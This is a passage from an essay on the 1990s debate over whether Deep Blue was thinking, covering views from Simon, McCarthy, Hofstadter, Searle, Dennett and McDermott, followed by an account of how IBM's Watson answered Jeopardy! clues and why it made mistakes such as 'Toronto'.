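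Simon had gone further in 1996, just after Deep Blue lost to Kasparov. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," he told the New York Times, in a report that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He believed that human thought combined recognition with selective search, and that any computer with a sense of where to look for an answer was thinking to some degree. Deep Blue used far more brute force than a person, which he admitted he had not foreseen in 1957, but he considered this a difference of proportion. However, alpha-beta pruning, which accounted for most of the search Deep Blue avoided, drops a move only after refuting it, whereas a master often never considers the move. Simon's comparison therefore fits which moves Deep Blue and a master ignored better than how they came to ignore them.

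### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy did not deny that computer chess belonged to AI, but he thought it had taught the field much less than it should have. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in Science, he took the fact that champion-level play required many millions of times as much computing as a human player needs as a measure of how poorly researchers understood the principles of intelligence. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

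McCarthy listed three abilities that human players use and that harder problems would demand. The simplest is discarding unpromising moves without searching them, as in Shannon's type B strategy, which programmers had largely given up. Another is reasoning by analogy, as when an early Soviet program rejected a move that had failed in a similar position unless it found something that might rescue the move this time. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each more or less separately, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy thought people could play chess on a board 8 squares by 32 almost as well as the normal game, but existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

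In a later footnote he added that someone had told him Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search, so his description was not quite right. His general criticism was more useful than the remark that the machine only calculated, because he said what was missing and where that would show. A Go position can have up to 361 moves, and he believed that no program could play Go well without dividing up the board. As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only with better ideas.

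McCarthy's criticism predated IBM's success, so it was not resentment of that success. He had already complained in the abstract of a 1989 draft, *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*, that chess programming had come to resemble a sport and a business. He suspected that big companies now found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research, and IBM's conduct in 1997 gave him no reason to change his mind.

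### Researchers with other programs to build

Researchers who preferred other methods had been dismissing fast chess machines for years. In 1991 several of them joined Hsu, then on the Deep Thought team, for a panel at the main international AI conference. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) collects the panelists' statements. Robert Levinson of the University of California, Santa Cruz, said that chess computers now matched masters and grandmasters in strength, but that this was "where their resemblance to human players ends". His own program, Morph, looked only one move ahead and learned patterns from the games it played, without being told what the pieces were worth. Levinson was accurately describing a difference in method, on behalf of a research programme that competed with brute force for attention.

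Jonathan Schaeffer told the same panel that most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science". He believed conventional methods would not be able to beat the world champion in a match "for a long time to come", and said it was easy to set up positions that even a machine a thousand times faster could not handle. Deep Blue won such a match six years later. Dennis DeCoste of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory also underestimated Deep Blue in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (1997), a paper for the AAAI-97 workshop written shortly before the rematch. He defended Deep Blue as legitimate AI research, but had "considerable doubts" that its brute-force style would be enough to beat Kasparov.

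Both men thought brute force was scientifically shallow, and both underestimated how well it would play. Their low opinion of the method may have affected their forecasts, but they also had technical reasons. DeCoste cited evidence that deeper search was bringing smaller and smaller gains. Tony Marsland, who sat on the same panel as Schaeffer, also wanted chess programs to search less exhaustively, but he still expected the champion to lose a 12-game match to a computer within 25 years.

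DeCoste also suggested why so many researchers equated Deep Blue with brute force. The team had published few games and little about its techniques, apparently to keep an advantage over Kasparov, and outsiders knew the machine mainly through papers on its predecessor. The full technical account came out only in 2002. A researcher in 1997 could read about the machine's speed on IBM's website but could not inspect its 8,000 evaluation features. Some of the dismissive descriptions may have come from people who had only IBM's publicity to go on.

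### An intelligent tool

In *What's Wrong With HAL?* (1997), also written for the AAAI-97 workshop, Ken Ford of NASA and Pat Hayes of the University of West Florida argued that Deep Blue was both intelligent and a tool. Unlike most of the others, they treated these as separate questions. They classed Deep Blue with scientific calculators because it had no agenda of its own and did nothing but find good moves. But they also argued that if chess takes intellectual ability, a machine that plays it well has some. If a dog were the second-best chess player in the world, they wrote, everyone would call it a very smart dog, even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

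Ford and Hayes did not regard being a tool as a shortcoming. They argued that people criticise chess programs for being narrow and thinking unlike humans only because they assume that AI's goal is an artificial person, whereas nobody complains that a cheese grater is bad at making omelettes. Ford and Hayes wanted machines that would extend human intellect as the steam shovel had extended human muscle. Such a machine has to differ from its user, since one with only human abilities would add little. They proposed seeing the match as one between Kasparov and a man with a chess tool, in which the man did remarkably well for someone who knew so little chess.

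This is a stronger position than IBM's, because Ford and Hayes did not need to belittle the machine to call it safe. They based their claim about control on the machine having no goals beyond its task, which was true of Deep Blue, but they were less convincing about machines in general. They blamed HAL's breakdown on its human-like design, which let mistrust between it and the crew make it paranoid. But in their own summary of the plot, the trouble starts when HAL has to keep dangerous secrets and lie to its friends. A machine with no human emotions could also receive conflicting instructions and act on them in ways its makers did not intend. Ford and Hayes gave good reasons for wanting AI to consist of tools, but a machine would not be a tool just because it thought differently from humans.

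## Hofstadter, Searle and McDermott on whether Deep Blue was thinking

Ford and Hayes argued that anything that plays chess well has some intellectual ability. Douglas Hofstadter had once made a much stronger claim. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. A program that could, he wrote, would have to be generally intelligent, and would then be as temperamental as a person. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", that is, to stop following a procedure and look at it from outside. He added that his opinions might change.

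In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, the New York Times interviewed Hofstadter for a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a player could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He said a decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him. He gave up his old view more than a year before Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov, so he was not simply making excuses for Kasparov's defeat.

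The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after the 1996 match, that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979 and that events had now disproved it. Deep Blue found extraordinary moves, but it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one (it can't, because bishops move only diagonally). Davis slightly understated how much chess knowledge the machine had. Its evaluation function could detect a pinned piece, for example, although it could use that information only to score positions.

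Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about a deeper point, the importance of being able to step outside the game. Kasparov had done this in 1996, when he won by working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that this ability would matter just as much even if a later program won. Deep Blue did win in 1997, but people had stepped outside the game for it. Joel Benjamin had spent months studying its mistakes, and the team changed its weights between games. Hofstadter had wrongly assumed that the player itself would need this ability.

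He also had a separate complaint, which Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes from a later profile. He said Deep Blue plays very good chess, but "so what?" In his view, it tells us nothing about how people play or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. Like McCarthy's remark about racing fruit flies, this complaint is about what researchers had learned, so it would hold even if the machine had been thinking in its own way.

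### Searle's Chess Room

The New York Times also interviewed John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. Searle did not have to revise his position, because he had argued since 1980 that running a program can never by itself amount to understanding. He said chess was mathematically trivial, since both players can see everything and every position has a best move. (In practice, as Shannon had shown, no machine could search far enough to find the best first move.) He said a machine that beat people at chess was no more important than a calculator that added better than they did. He argued that human intelligence required consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move, or about whether its wife was bored by the length of the games.

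Searle set out the argument properly in 1999, when he reviewed Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil, an inventor and software engineer, expected computers to overtake human intelligence soon and eventually to persuade people that they were conscious. He had predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and he offered this as a reason to trust his other forecasts.

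Searle's answer was a new version of his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room. Searle (1980) presented the original in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which discussed programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program would answer, as a person would, that he did not. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he would not understand any of the Chinese.

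The Chess Room applies the same idea to Deep Blue:

1. A chess computer handles symbols according to a program. The symbols stand for pieces and moves only because people use them that way, and the computer would do exactly the same if they stood for dance steps.
2. A man who does not know chess could follow the program by hand. Locked in a room, he receives symbols, looks up in a rule book what to do with them, and passes other symbols out.
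3. If the rule book is good enough, he will win games, and people outside will say that he understands chess.
4. He does not understand chess. He does not even know that he is playing it.
5. Following the program is therefore not enough for understanding chess.
6. So a computer does not understand chess merely because it runs the program.

Searle concluded that no program could produce understanding on its own. His argument applies whether the rule book describes brute-force search, a highly selective search or an exact copy of a master's procedure. He said the same of neural networks, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that they can. But he did not conclude that machines can't think. He called the brain a biological machine, and he had no objection in principle to artificial hardware that caused consciousness as brains do.

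He concluded that Deep Blue was about as relevant to human psychology as a pocket calculator. Any calculator can beat any mathematician at arithmetic, and nobody takes this as a blow to human dignity. It shows that engineers can build tools that let people do things better or faster than they could unaided. He wrote that the real contest had been between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers, much as Hsu and Ford and Hayes had described it. But he also complained that the programmers had done nothing to correct the public's belief that Deep Blue worked like Kasparov, only better. This was unfair, since IBM's website and the team had been denying it since 1996.

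Searle accepted that people could call Deep Blue more intelligent than Kasparov if they meant only that it got better results. He called this sense of the word "observer-relative" because it depends on how people use the machine. In the other sense, which concerns a creature's own mental life, Searle said he was more intelligent than his dog, but the word did not apply to watches and calculators at all. He was willing to assume that computers would one day do everything Kurzweil predicted, because his argument did not depend on their failing at anything.

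Searle's argument supports his claim that machines like Deep Blue don't understand what they are doing, but it puts no limit on what a "tool" in his sense can do. He nevertheless later extended the argument to Watson and to fears of superintelligence.

### The systems reply

Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999 that the man in the room acts only as the central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also accused Searle of circular reasoning for assuming that the man understands nothing because he is "just a computer". Searle had used that phrase, but he was right to say that his argument does not need it,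 because a man who has never learned chess does not know chess, whatever one thinks about computers.

Kurzweil also objected that the man would need millions of years to follow the program. This is true of Deep Blue's program too. The machine searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes, and an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each. A man who carried out one instruction a second could take 29 million years to make a single move. Searle answered that he had never meant the example to be practical. He argued that adding more steps of the same kind, even billions of them, would not give the symbols a meaning.

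That is a fair answer, but the size of the task may affect how convincing the story feels. A reader pictures a man with a rule book and a few sheets of paper, and is sure that nothing there understands chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this complaint in 1982, also in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Searle had mocked the idea that a person together with some "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. Dennett suggested instead picturing a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff, and said it was easier to believe that such a system might have powers that none of its parts had.

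Hofstadter shared Dennett's view of Searle's argument. In their book *The Mind's I*, they had reprinted Searle's paper, followed by a rebuttal based on the systems reply. So although Hofstadter and Searle both denied that Deep Blue was thinking, Hofstadter thought that the right program would have a mind, while Searle thought that no program could have one just by running.

Searle had first heard the systems reply from colleagues at Berkeley, and he answered it in the 1980 paper. He imagined the man memorising the rule book, leaving the room and doing all the calculations in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, Searle argued, but he still understands nothing, so the system understands nothing either. In Dennett's view this confuses two levels. A person can enjoy a pizza, but it is pointless to look for the part of the person that enjoys it. Searle replied that he accepted the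 difference between levels but that it didn't help, because neither the man nor the whole system has any way to get from syntax, the rules for handling the symbols, to semantics, what the symbols mean.

The memorising argument is weaker than Searle thought. When someone catches a ball, their brain works out roughly where it will come down, though they may be unable to do or even follow the calculation. People contain processes whose workings they know nothing about, so the man's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it. But this does not show that the system does understand, and Searle had reason to complain that his opponents simply insisted that it did. Their underlying disagreement was about whether understanding consists in what a system can do or in something further that brains produce, and no chess match could have settled that.

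Searle's argument is also easier to make about chess than about Chinese. The Chinese Room can give a sensible answer to any question, which is some reason to think that something in it understands. The Chess Room produces only moves and could not answer Davis's question about the bishop, so one can accept the systems reply completely and still deny that Deep Blue understood much about chess.

In the same 1982 letter, Dennett pointed out that a program connected to an oil refinery really controls the refinery rather than simulating control, and that a program can guide nuclear missiles in the same way. In his published answer, Searle conceded that a robot could in principle reproduce human behaviour exactly without having any mental states. So even if Searle was right about understanding, a machine that understood nothing could still do whatever a person can do, including cause harm.

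### McDermott on narrow and "blind" machines

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) agreed with the critics that the machine was not really intelligent, but thought most of them had the wrong reason. He taught artificial intelligence and had told his introductory class in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. A shorter version of the article appeared in the New York Times on May 14, 1997, three days after the rematch ended.

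McDermott's own reason for doubting that Deep Blue was very intelligent was its narrowness. It could win a game of chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, and it could not discuss the game it had just won. McDermott thought intelligence was mainly breadth, the ability to respond creatively to many kinds of situation. By the end of the article he was willing to call Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent, since it knew a tremendous amount about one tiny area.

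Other commentators said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it did not understand positions and only searched through millions of them "blindly". McDermott answered that they were assuming intelligent behaviour must come from intelligent steps. Saying that a player finds good moves because part of their brain is good at judging positions does not explain how that part judges them. The explanation is complete only when it reaches steps that take no intelligence, such as the firing of single neurons. The calculations of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

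This is enough to reject the word "blind", but it doesn't show that Deep Blue was intelligent. A pocket calculator also consists of steps that need no intelligence, as does everything at some level. Intelligence therefore has to be judged by what the steps achieve together, and by that standard McDermott's complaint about Deep Blue's narrowness still applied.

When people told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked them, "How do you know?" They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds. McDermott compared chess with speech recognition, which computers then handled with a statistical method called hidden Markov models. Someone might object that they recognise words differently, because they have never heard of a hidden Markov model and words just sound familiar to them.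 That objection is silly, because nobody can observe how their own brain recognises a word.

The same doubt applies to de Groot's count of 44 positions, which includes only those the master was aware of considering. McDermott suggested that much of grandmasters' skill might come from comparing the board with some 10,000 positions they had studied, and he did not believe that they secretly search as Deep Blue does. The right position "just occurs" to the player. If a computer did the same thing with the same results, anyone could watch it go through all 10,000 positions. The process would look like drudgery, and people would call it lookup, though they would call it insight in a grandmaster.

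Dennett took this further on the tenth anniversary of the match. In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), he in effect redescribed the human champion as mere computation, calling Kasparov's brain a massively parallel search engine with excellent methods of pruning and asking, "what do neurons know about chess?" Nobody, including Kasparov, knew how he chose his moves, so Dennett saw no evidence yet that Kasparov's method was very different from Deep Blue's.

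Dennett went too far. He himself accepted that Kasparov's search must have had a dramatically different shape from Deep Blue's, because Kasparov could recognise and ignore huge numbers of lines that the machine had to work through. Kasparov also found the machine's weaknesses during the 1996 match, while it could not adapt to him at all. McDermott's question does not refute the claim that the two players used different methods, but the evidence for that claim is how they behaved. What grandmasters notice about their own thinking is poor evidence for it.

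McDermott argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. Hofstadter had used the same image a year earlier to make the opposite point. He compared playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping, and concluded that the machine had played without thinking. McDermott compared thinking itself to flying, with flapping as the human way of doing it, so he could say that the machine was thinking by other means. Everyone agrees that aeroplanes fly, because flying just means travelling through the air, however it is done. The two men disagreed about whether thinking is also defined by its results, and the comparison cannot settle that.

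### When it is fair to change the test

If a machine wins a game without the trait that the game was supposed to reveal, it is reasonable to stop using the game to test machines for that trait, though people who complain about the AI effect sometimes treat any change of test as cheating. A letter without spelling mistakes, for example, used to be fair evidence that the writer could spell. It has been much weaker evidence since the spelling checker, so an employer might stop judging applicants by it because the task no longer requires the skill. Chess may be similar. Among people, very strong play goes with an ability to learn and plan, but this may not be true of machines.

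Changing the test for thinking becomes evasion when someone rules out every method a machine uses because a machine uses it. Chung-Jen Tan came close to this when he said that people call a problem AI only until they understand it. By that standard, every working program would fail once its makers could explain it. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* called Deep Blue "just a machine", with no more of a mind than a flowerpot. Calling Deep Blue a machine doesn't by itself show that it wasn't thinking, and Searle would have agreed, since he thought the brain was a machine too.

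To tell the two apart, one needs evidence other than the machine's success that it lacks the trait. Anyone who argues "It won, so winning can't take thought" is assuming that machines don't think. Murray Campbell's example of the altered pawn move, which would have stopped Deep Blue but not a grandmaster, is real evidence, and so is Davis's question about the bishop. A machine could pass either test, and neither depends on a general view about machines.

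By this standard, Hofstadter could fairly conclude in 1996 that a machine can play championship chess without general intelligence. He had stated in 1979 that he thought a champion would need a general intelligence able to step outside the game, and Deep Blue plainly didn't have one. But he also said that chess did not require thought, which is a bigger claim. It is true only if a selective search guided by thousands of pieces of chess knowledge is not a kind of thought. Hofstadter's evidence showed that the machine was narrow, which doesn't settle that question, and Herbert Simon, interviewed for the same newspaper report, said that such a search was a kind of thought.

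Hofstadter's choice of a replacement for chess was weaker still. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit. Now he removed only chess from the list, saying that music and literature required a soul, and that chess had none of the joy, resignation and mortality that music deals with. The same sort of intuition had misled him about chess, so he should have trusted it less the second time. He said he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level but, to his credit, he did not say that music by a computer wouldn't count.

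Hofstadter later tested a similar idea in a lecture at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. A pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and a piece by a composing program called EMI, and Hofstadter asked the audience to guess which was which. One listener thought the second piece was "clearly the genuine Chopin", and many of the music faculty agreed, but it was EMI's. Hofstadter could have answered that composing in Chopin's style had never needed a soul either, and the reasoning would have been as good as it was for chess. But each time someone responds this way, it becomes more likely that their idea of what thinking involves was wrong from the start, and that there are several ways to do what people do by thinking.

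Paul Saffo, of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, foresaw in 1996 that the test would change again. He told the New York Times that people who feared machines need not worry yet, and asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?" He suggested the game of Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited. "Arbitrary" is a fair criticism if nobody says beforehand what a machine would prove by passing, because people can then drop the test as soon as a machine passes it. But it also undermines Saffo's reassurance, because if the measure is arbitrary, a machine's failure means as little as its success, and computers being bad at Go is no reason to worry less.

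Saffo's examples were less arbitrary than he suggested. McCarthy said he chose Go because a program would have to divide up the board as people do. To fill in the tax form, a machine would have to read ordinary documents and work out which rules apply to a particular person's life. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) called this kind of ability common sense. He contrasted it with formal intelligence, which is enough for chess because the rules are exact and nothing outside the board matters. He thought Deep Blue had real formal intelligence but no common sense.

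Van Gelder traced the demand for breadth back to René Descartes, who proposed in the 17th century that people could tell a machine from a person by trying to converse with it and seeing how many different things it could do. The standard is centuries older than Deep Blue, so nobody invented it to deny Deep Blue credit. A machine could also meet it. McDermott, who relied on this standard, had already said that an intelligent computer's calculations would look blind too, which ruled out the easiest excuse for denying that a machine was intelligent.

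But van Gelder also concluded from it that machines would remain our intellectual inferiors and "subject to our dominion" until researchers solved the problem of common sense. He expected researchers to solve it eventually, though he thought it might well take centuries. His confidence that people would stay in charge therefore depended on his forecast of how long machines would lack common sense.

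## Watson: how it answered questions, and why critics called it lookup

IBM's next match against human champions was on *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz that posed a much broader task than chess. Three contestants answer clues on almost any subject, written in everyday English full of hints, puns and jokes. They must phrase each answer as a question, so someone who thinks a clue describes narcolepsy replies "What is narcolepsy?" The first to press a buzzer gets to answer, and gains the clue's dollar value if correct or loses it if wrong.

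IBM built Watson to compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with a core team of about 20 people led by David Ferrucci, an AI researcher at the company. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that IBM wanted a challenge that would rival Deep Blue in public interest but have a clearer use in business. Companies keep much of what they know in ordinary documents, and a search engine only points to documents that might contain an answer.

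The team examined 20,000 old clues and found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". The 200 most common words covered less than half the clues. Special databases for the common types would therefore have left most of the problem unsolved, so the team looked for general ways of finding answers in existing text.

### One clue from start to finish

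The team called its design DeepQA (QA stands for question answering). Ferrucci (2010) illustrated it with a $600 biology clue in a slide presentation also called *Building Watson*. According to the clue, mitosis splits the nucleus of a dividing cell and cytokinesis splits the "liquid cushioning the nucleus". The task was to name the liquid, which is cytoplasm.

Watson began by analysing the clue. Its programs worked out the grammar. In a clue containing "this liquid", they marked that phrase as the part the answer would replace and recorded that the answer should be a liquid. They also looked for puns and for clues that needed splitting up. For example, to find the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, Watson had to identify the four countries before it could compare them.

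Next, Watson searched its stored text for possible answers. It had no internet connection during the game, but the team had loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works, plus related passages from the web. The team kept the search broad because Watson could not recover a correct answer it missed at this stage. For the biology clue, the candidates included organelle, vacuole, cytoplasm, plasma, mitochondria and blood. Watson usually produced several hundred candidates, and a quick check reduced them to about 100 for closer study.

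More than 50 scoring programs then assessed the evidence for each candidate. One kind of score measured whether the candidate was a liquid. Plasma got 0.7 and cytoplasm only 0.2, so on this score alone Watson would have answered wrongly. But Watson also retrieved a passage describing cytoplasm as a fluid surrounding the nucleus. WordNet, a hand-made database of relations between words, did not show whether a fluid is a liquid, but Watson had learned from large amounts of text that it is, and this raised cytoplasm's score.

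Other programs compared grammar, dates and places. One clue was about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson found a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that day. A program that counts shared words scores Ford and Nixon about equally, since both names are in the same sentence. A program that compares grammatical structure scores Nixon higher, because the clue is about the man who received the pardon. Another clue was about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594. Watson's leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a program that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

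Watson then combined the scores, as Murdock and Tesauro describe in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*. It multiplied each of a candidate's scores by a weight and added up the results, along with a constant, to get a total, E. It turned E into a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer was correct:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50 per cent, and higher totals bring it closer to 100. Suppose Watson used only two scores, one for the type of answer, with a weight of 2, and one for supporting passages, with a weight of 4, and then added a constant of −2. The type scores in this example come from Ferrucci's slide, and the other numbers are made up. If plasma scores 0.7 for type and 0.1 for passages, its total is 1.4 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.2, which gives a confidence of 45 per cent. If cytoplasm scores 0.2 and 0.9, its total is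 0.4 + 3.6 − 2 = 2, which gives 88 per cent, so it wins because its higher passage score, which has twice the weight, more than makes up for its lower type score.

The real system had 550 such scores for each candidate. Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that Watson learned the weights for these scores from about 25,000 old clues. The clues supplied 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, with each answer labeled right or wrong. The team also tried neural networks and several other methods, but this simple formula worked best.

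Finally, Watson had to decide whether to buzz. On a $600 clue, an answer with 88 per cent confidence gains $456 on average (0.88 × 600 − 0.12 × 600), while one with 45 per cent confidence loses $60. If nothing else mattered, Watson should buzz whenever its confidence was above 50 per cent, but the best threshold also depends on the scores and on what the opponents might do. According to *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report on a talk by Ferrucci, the threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind, so that it would take more risks to catch up.

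All this took about two hours per clue on a single processor. The team cut this to about three seconds by spreading the work over more than 2,800 processors.

### How far "lookup" fits

The economist Gary Smith made the lookup charge plainly in an interview excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"*. He said that a computer asked for the sixteenth president doesn't know what the words mean, but can "rummage through Wikipedia-like sources" and match those words to Abraham Lincoln. He said computers are helpless with puns, jokes and riddles, which they can't look up.

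Ferrucci and colleagues reported that Watson could find the answer ready-made in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues, so calling its method lookup, in that sense, is wrong for nearly every clue.

If lookup means searching text, researchers had already tried it, with much worse results than Watson's. Before designing DeepQA, the team tested two existing question-answering systems on *Jeopardy!* clues, IBM's PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, which was developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. PIQUANT had been among the top few systems in a standard competition, and its stored text contained the answers to more than 90 per cent of the test clues, but it answered only 13 per cent correctly.

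Brown, Epstein and colleagues (*Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, 2013) later removed all 50 scoring programs to measure how much they contributed. Watson then had to choose between candidates using only information from its search.

| System | Correct when answering every clue |
|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 13% |
| OpenEphyra | under 15% |
| Watson without its evidence scorers | 50.0% |
| Full Watson | 71.1% |

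The comparison between the older systems and Watson is rough, because the tests used different clues and the team had made little effort to adapt the older systems. But Watson was also far ahead on the clues each system was surest of, which matters because contestants can choose which clues to answer. PIQUANT was right 47 per cent of the time on the 5 per cent of clues it was surest of. By 2010 Watson was right about 85 per cent of the time on the 70 per cent it was surest of.

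The 50 per cent figure partly supports Smith, since a good search and some learned ranking could answer half the clues without closely examining the evidence. Some categories were especially suited to this approach. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, noted that matching song lyrics would be nearly enough for a program to handle a category called "Beatles People". Except for a few puzzles, whose answers it assembled from parts, Watson could only give answers that appeared in its stored text and lists.

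But the search left Watson with a long list of candidates. The correct answer was among the top 250 for about 85 per cent of clues, so a random pick from them would have been right about once in 300 clues. Choosing the most prominent candidate could also go wrong. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia had higher search-engine scores than Argentina, the correct answer, because the news had often reported Bolivia's border dispute with Chile. Watson ranked Argentina higher because the evidence about location and the grammar of the passages supported it.

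Brown and colleagues found that removing any one of Watson's 50 scoring programs never lowered its accuracy by as much as a percentage point. The term "lookup" describes how Watson searched for possible answers, but not how it then weighed many kinds of evidence for each one.

Smith was also wrong about wordplay. In the same interview, as published by Mind Matters (2019), he said IBM had not wanted any ambiguous questions. IBM and the show's producers did agree to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, or that the host had to explain. But Watson's practice games used real episodes, puns included. The team also built methods for particular kinds of puzzle, such as a category in which the answer is a pair of rhyming words. To answer "It's where Pele stores his ball", the program had to split the clue in two, find words for the ball and for the storage place, and combine a pair that rhymed,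 "soccer locker".

### The match

Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 *Jeopardy!* games in a row in 2004, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest champions. They played two games at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in January 2011, and the show broadcast them over three evenings in February. Markoff (2011) reported in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* that Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first evening, with Jennings at $2,000. After the second, Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

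Two games prove little in a quiz with so much luck, so Watson's practice record is better evidence. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that in late 2010 Watson won 39 of 55 games against players who had reached the semi-finals or final of the show's Tournament of Champions. Gerald Tesauro, who had helped tune Deep Blue's evaluation function, worked on Watson's betting and buzzing. In simulations, Watson won 50 per cent of games with simple rules for these decisions and 70 per cent with the team's more advanced methods. Its strategy therefore contributed a good deal to its victories, in addition to its ability to answer questions.

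The buzzer also helped Watson. Contestants cannot buzz until a light shows that the host has finished reading, and pressing too early locks them out for a fraction of a second. Jennings and Rutter were good at anticipating the light, while Watson waited for it and could react in as little as 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high. In one round it was first on 24 of 30 clues. Tesauro and colleagues had estimated that Watson would win about 70 per cent of contested buzzes against two players of this standard, compared with a third if all three were equally fast.

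Their figures also suggest that Watson was no better than its opponents at finding the right answer. From past games, they estimated that the very best players try to answer 85.5 per cent of ordinary clues and get 91.5 per cent of those right, so they correctly answer 78 per cent of all clues. Watson got 71 per cent right when it had to answer every clue. These numbers come from different sets of clues, so the gap is approximate, but they make it likely that Watson's margin of victory owed more to its speed on the buzzer than to better answers. Both opponents said the buzzer was not necessarily an unfair advantage, and Rutter pointed out that he had beaten Watson to it a couple of times.

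### Toronto and other mistakes

Watson's most famous mistake came in the final round of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks.

The question marks showed that Watson's confidence was low. Ferrucci later put it at 14 per cent for Toronto, 11 per cent for Chicago and 10 per cent for Omaha. (An early eWeek report, *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, gave about 30 per cent for Toronto.) The journalist Stephen Baker, in an article quoted by Mind Matters (2019), pointed out that Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue, but in the final round it had to answer. It bet only $947. Its answer was absurd,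 but its confidence estimate and its betting had both worked as intended.

Watson could answer "Toronto" when the category called for a U.S. city because it weighed the category against other evidence instead of treating it as a firm rule. It had learned from old clues that categories are often a poor guide. Ferrucci's team had tried strict rules earlier, but they caused new mistakes. When Watson kept failing to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", the team made it choose from the usual twelve, and it then missed a clue about Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar. A person can see that the city must be in the United States but that the month need not be one of the usual twelve.

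The clue was also a poor fit for Watson. The New Atlantis (2011) noted that none of the clue's words point strongly to Chicago, so matching text would not help much. A person might think of large American cities with two airports and then recall that Chicago has Midway and O'Hare, which is named after a Navy pilot.

Another mistake is more worrying because Watson gave its answer fairly high confidence. It had to name the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904, and it answered "leg" with 61 per cent confidence. It had found a passage saying that Eyser's left leg was made of wood, but had no way to identify the wood as the odd part. Another clue was for a four-letter word for a summit whose first three letters mean a kind of simian. The answer is "apex", but Watson ranked "peak" first, which fits the definition but ignores the condition on the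 first three letters.

During development, Watson also missed a clue that said an exclamation point was warranted for the "end of" this in 1918. The correct answer was World War I, but Watson answered "a sentence". Exclamation points come at the end of sentences, so its answer fits most of the words in the clue but misses the joke. These mistakes suggest that Watson could find strong associations between words without understanding the situation they described. They do not show that it only matched keywords, because keyword matching alone would have left Ford and Nixon tied.

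### What the critics objected to

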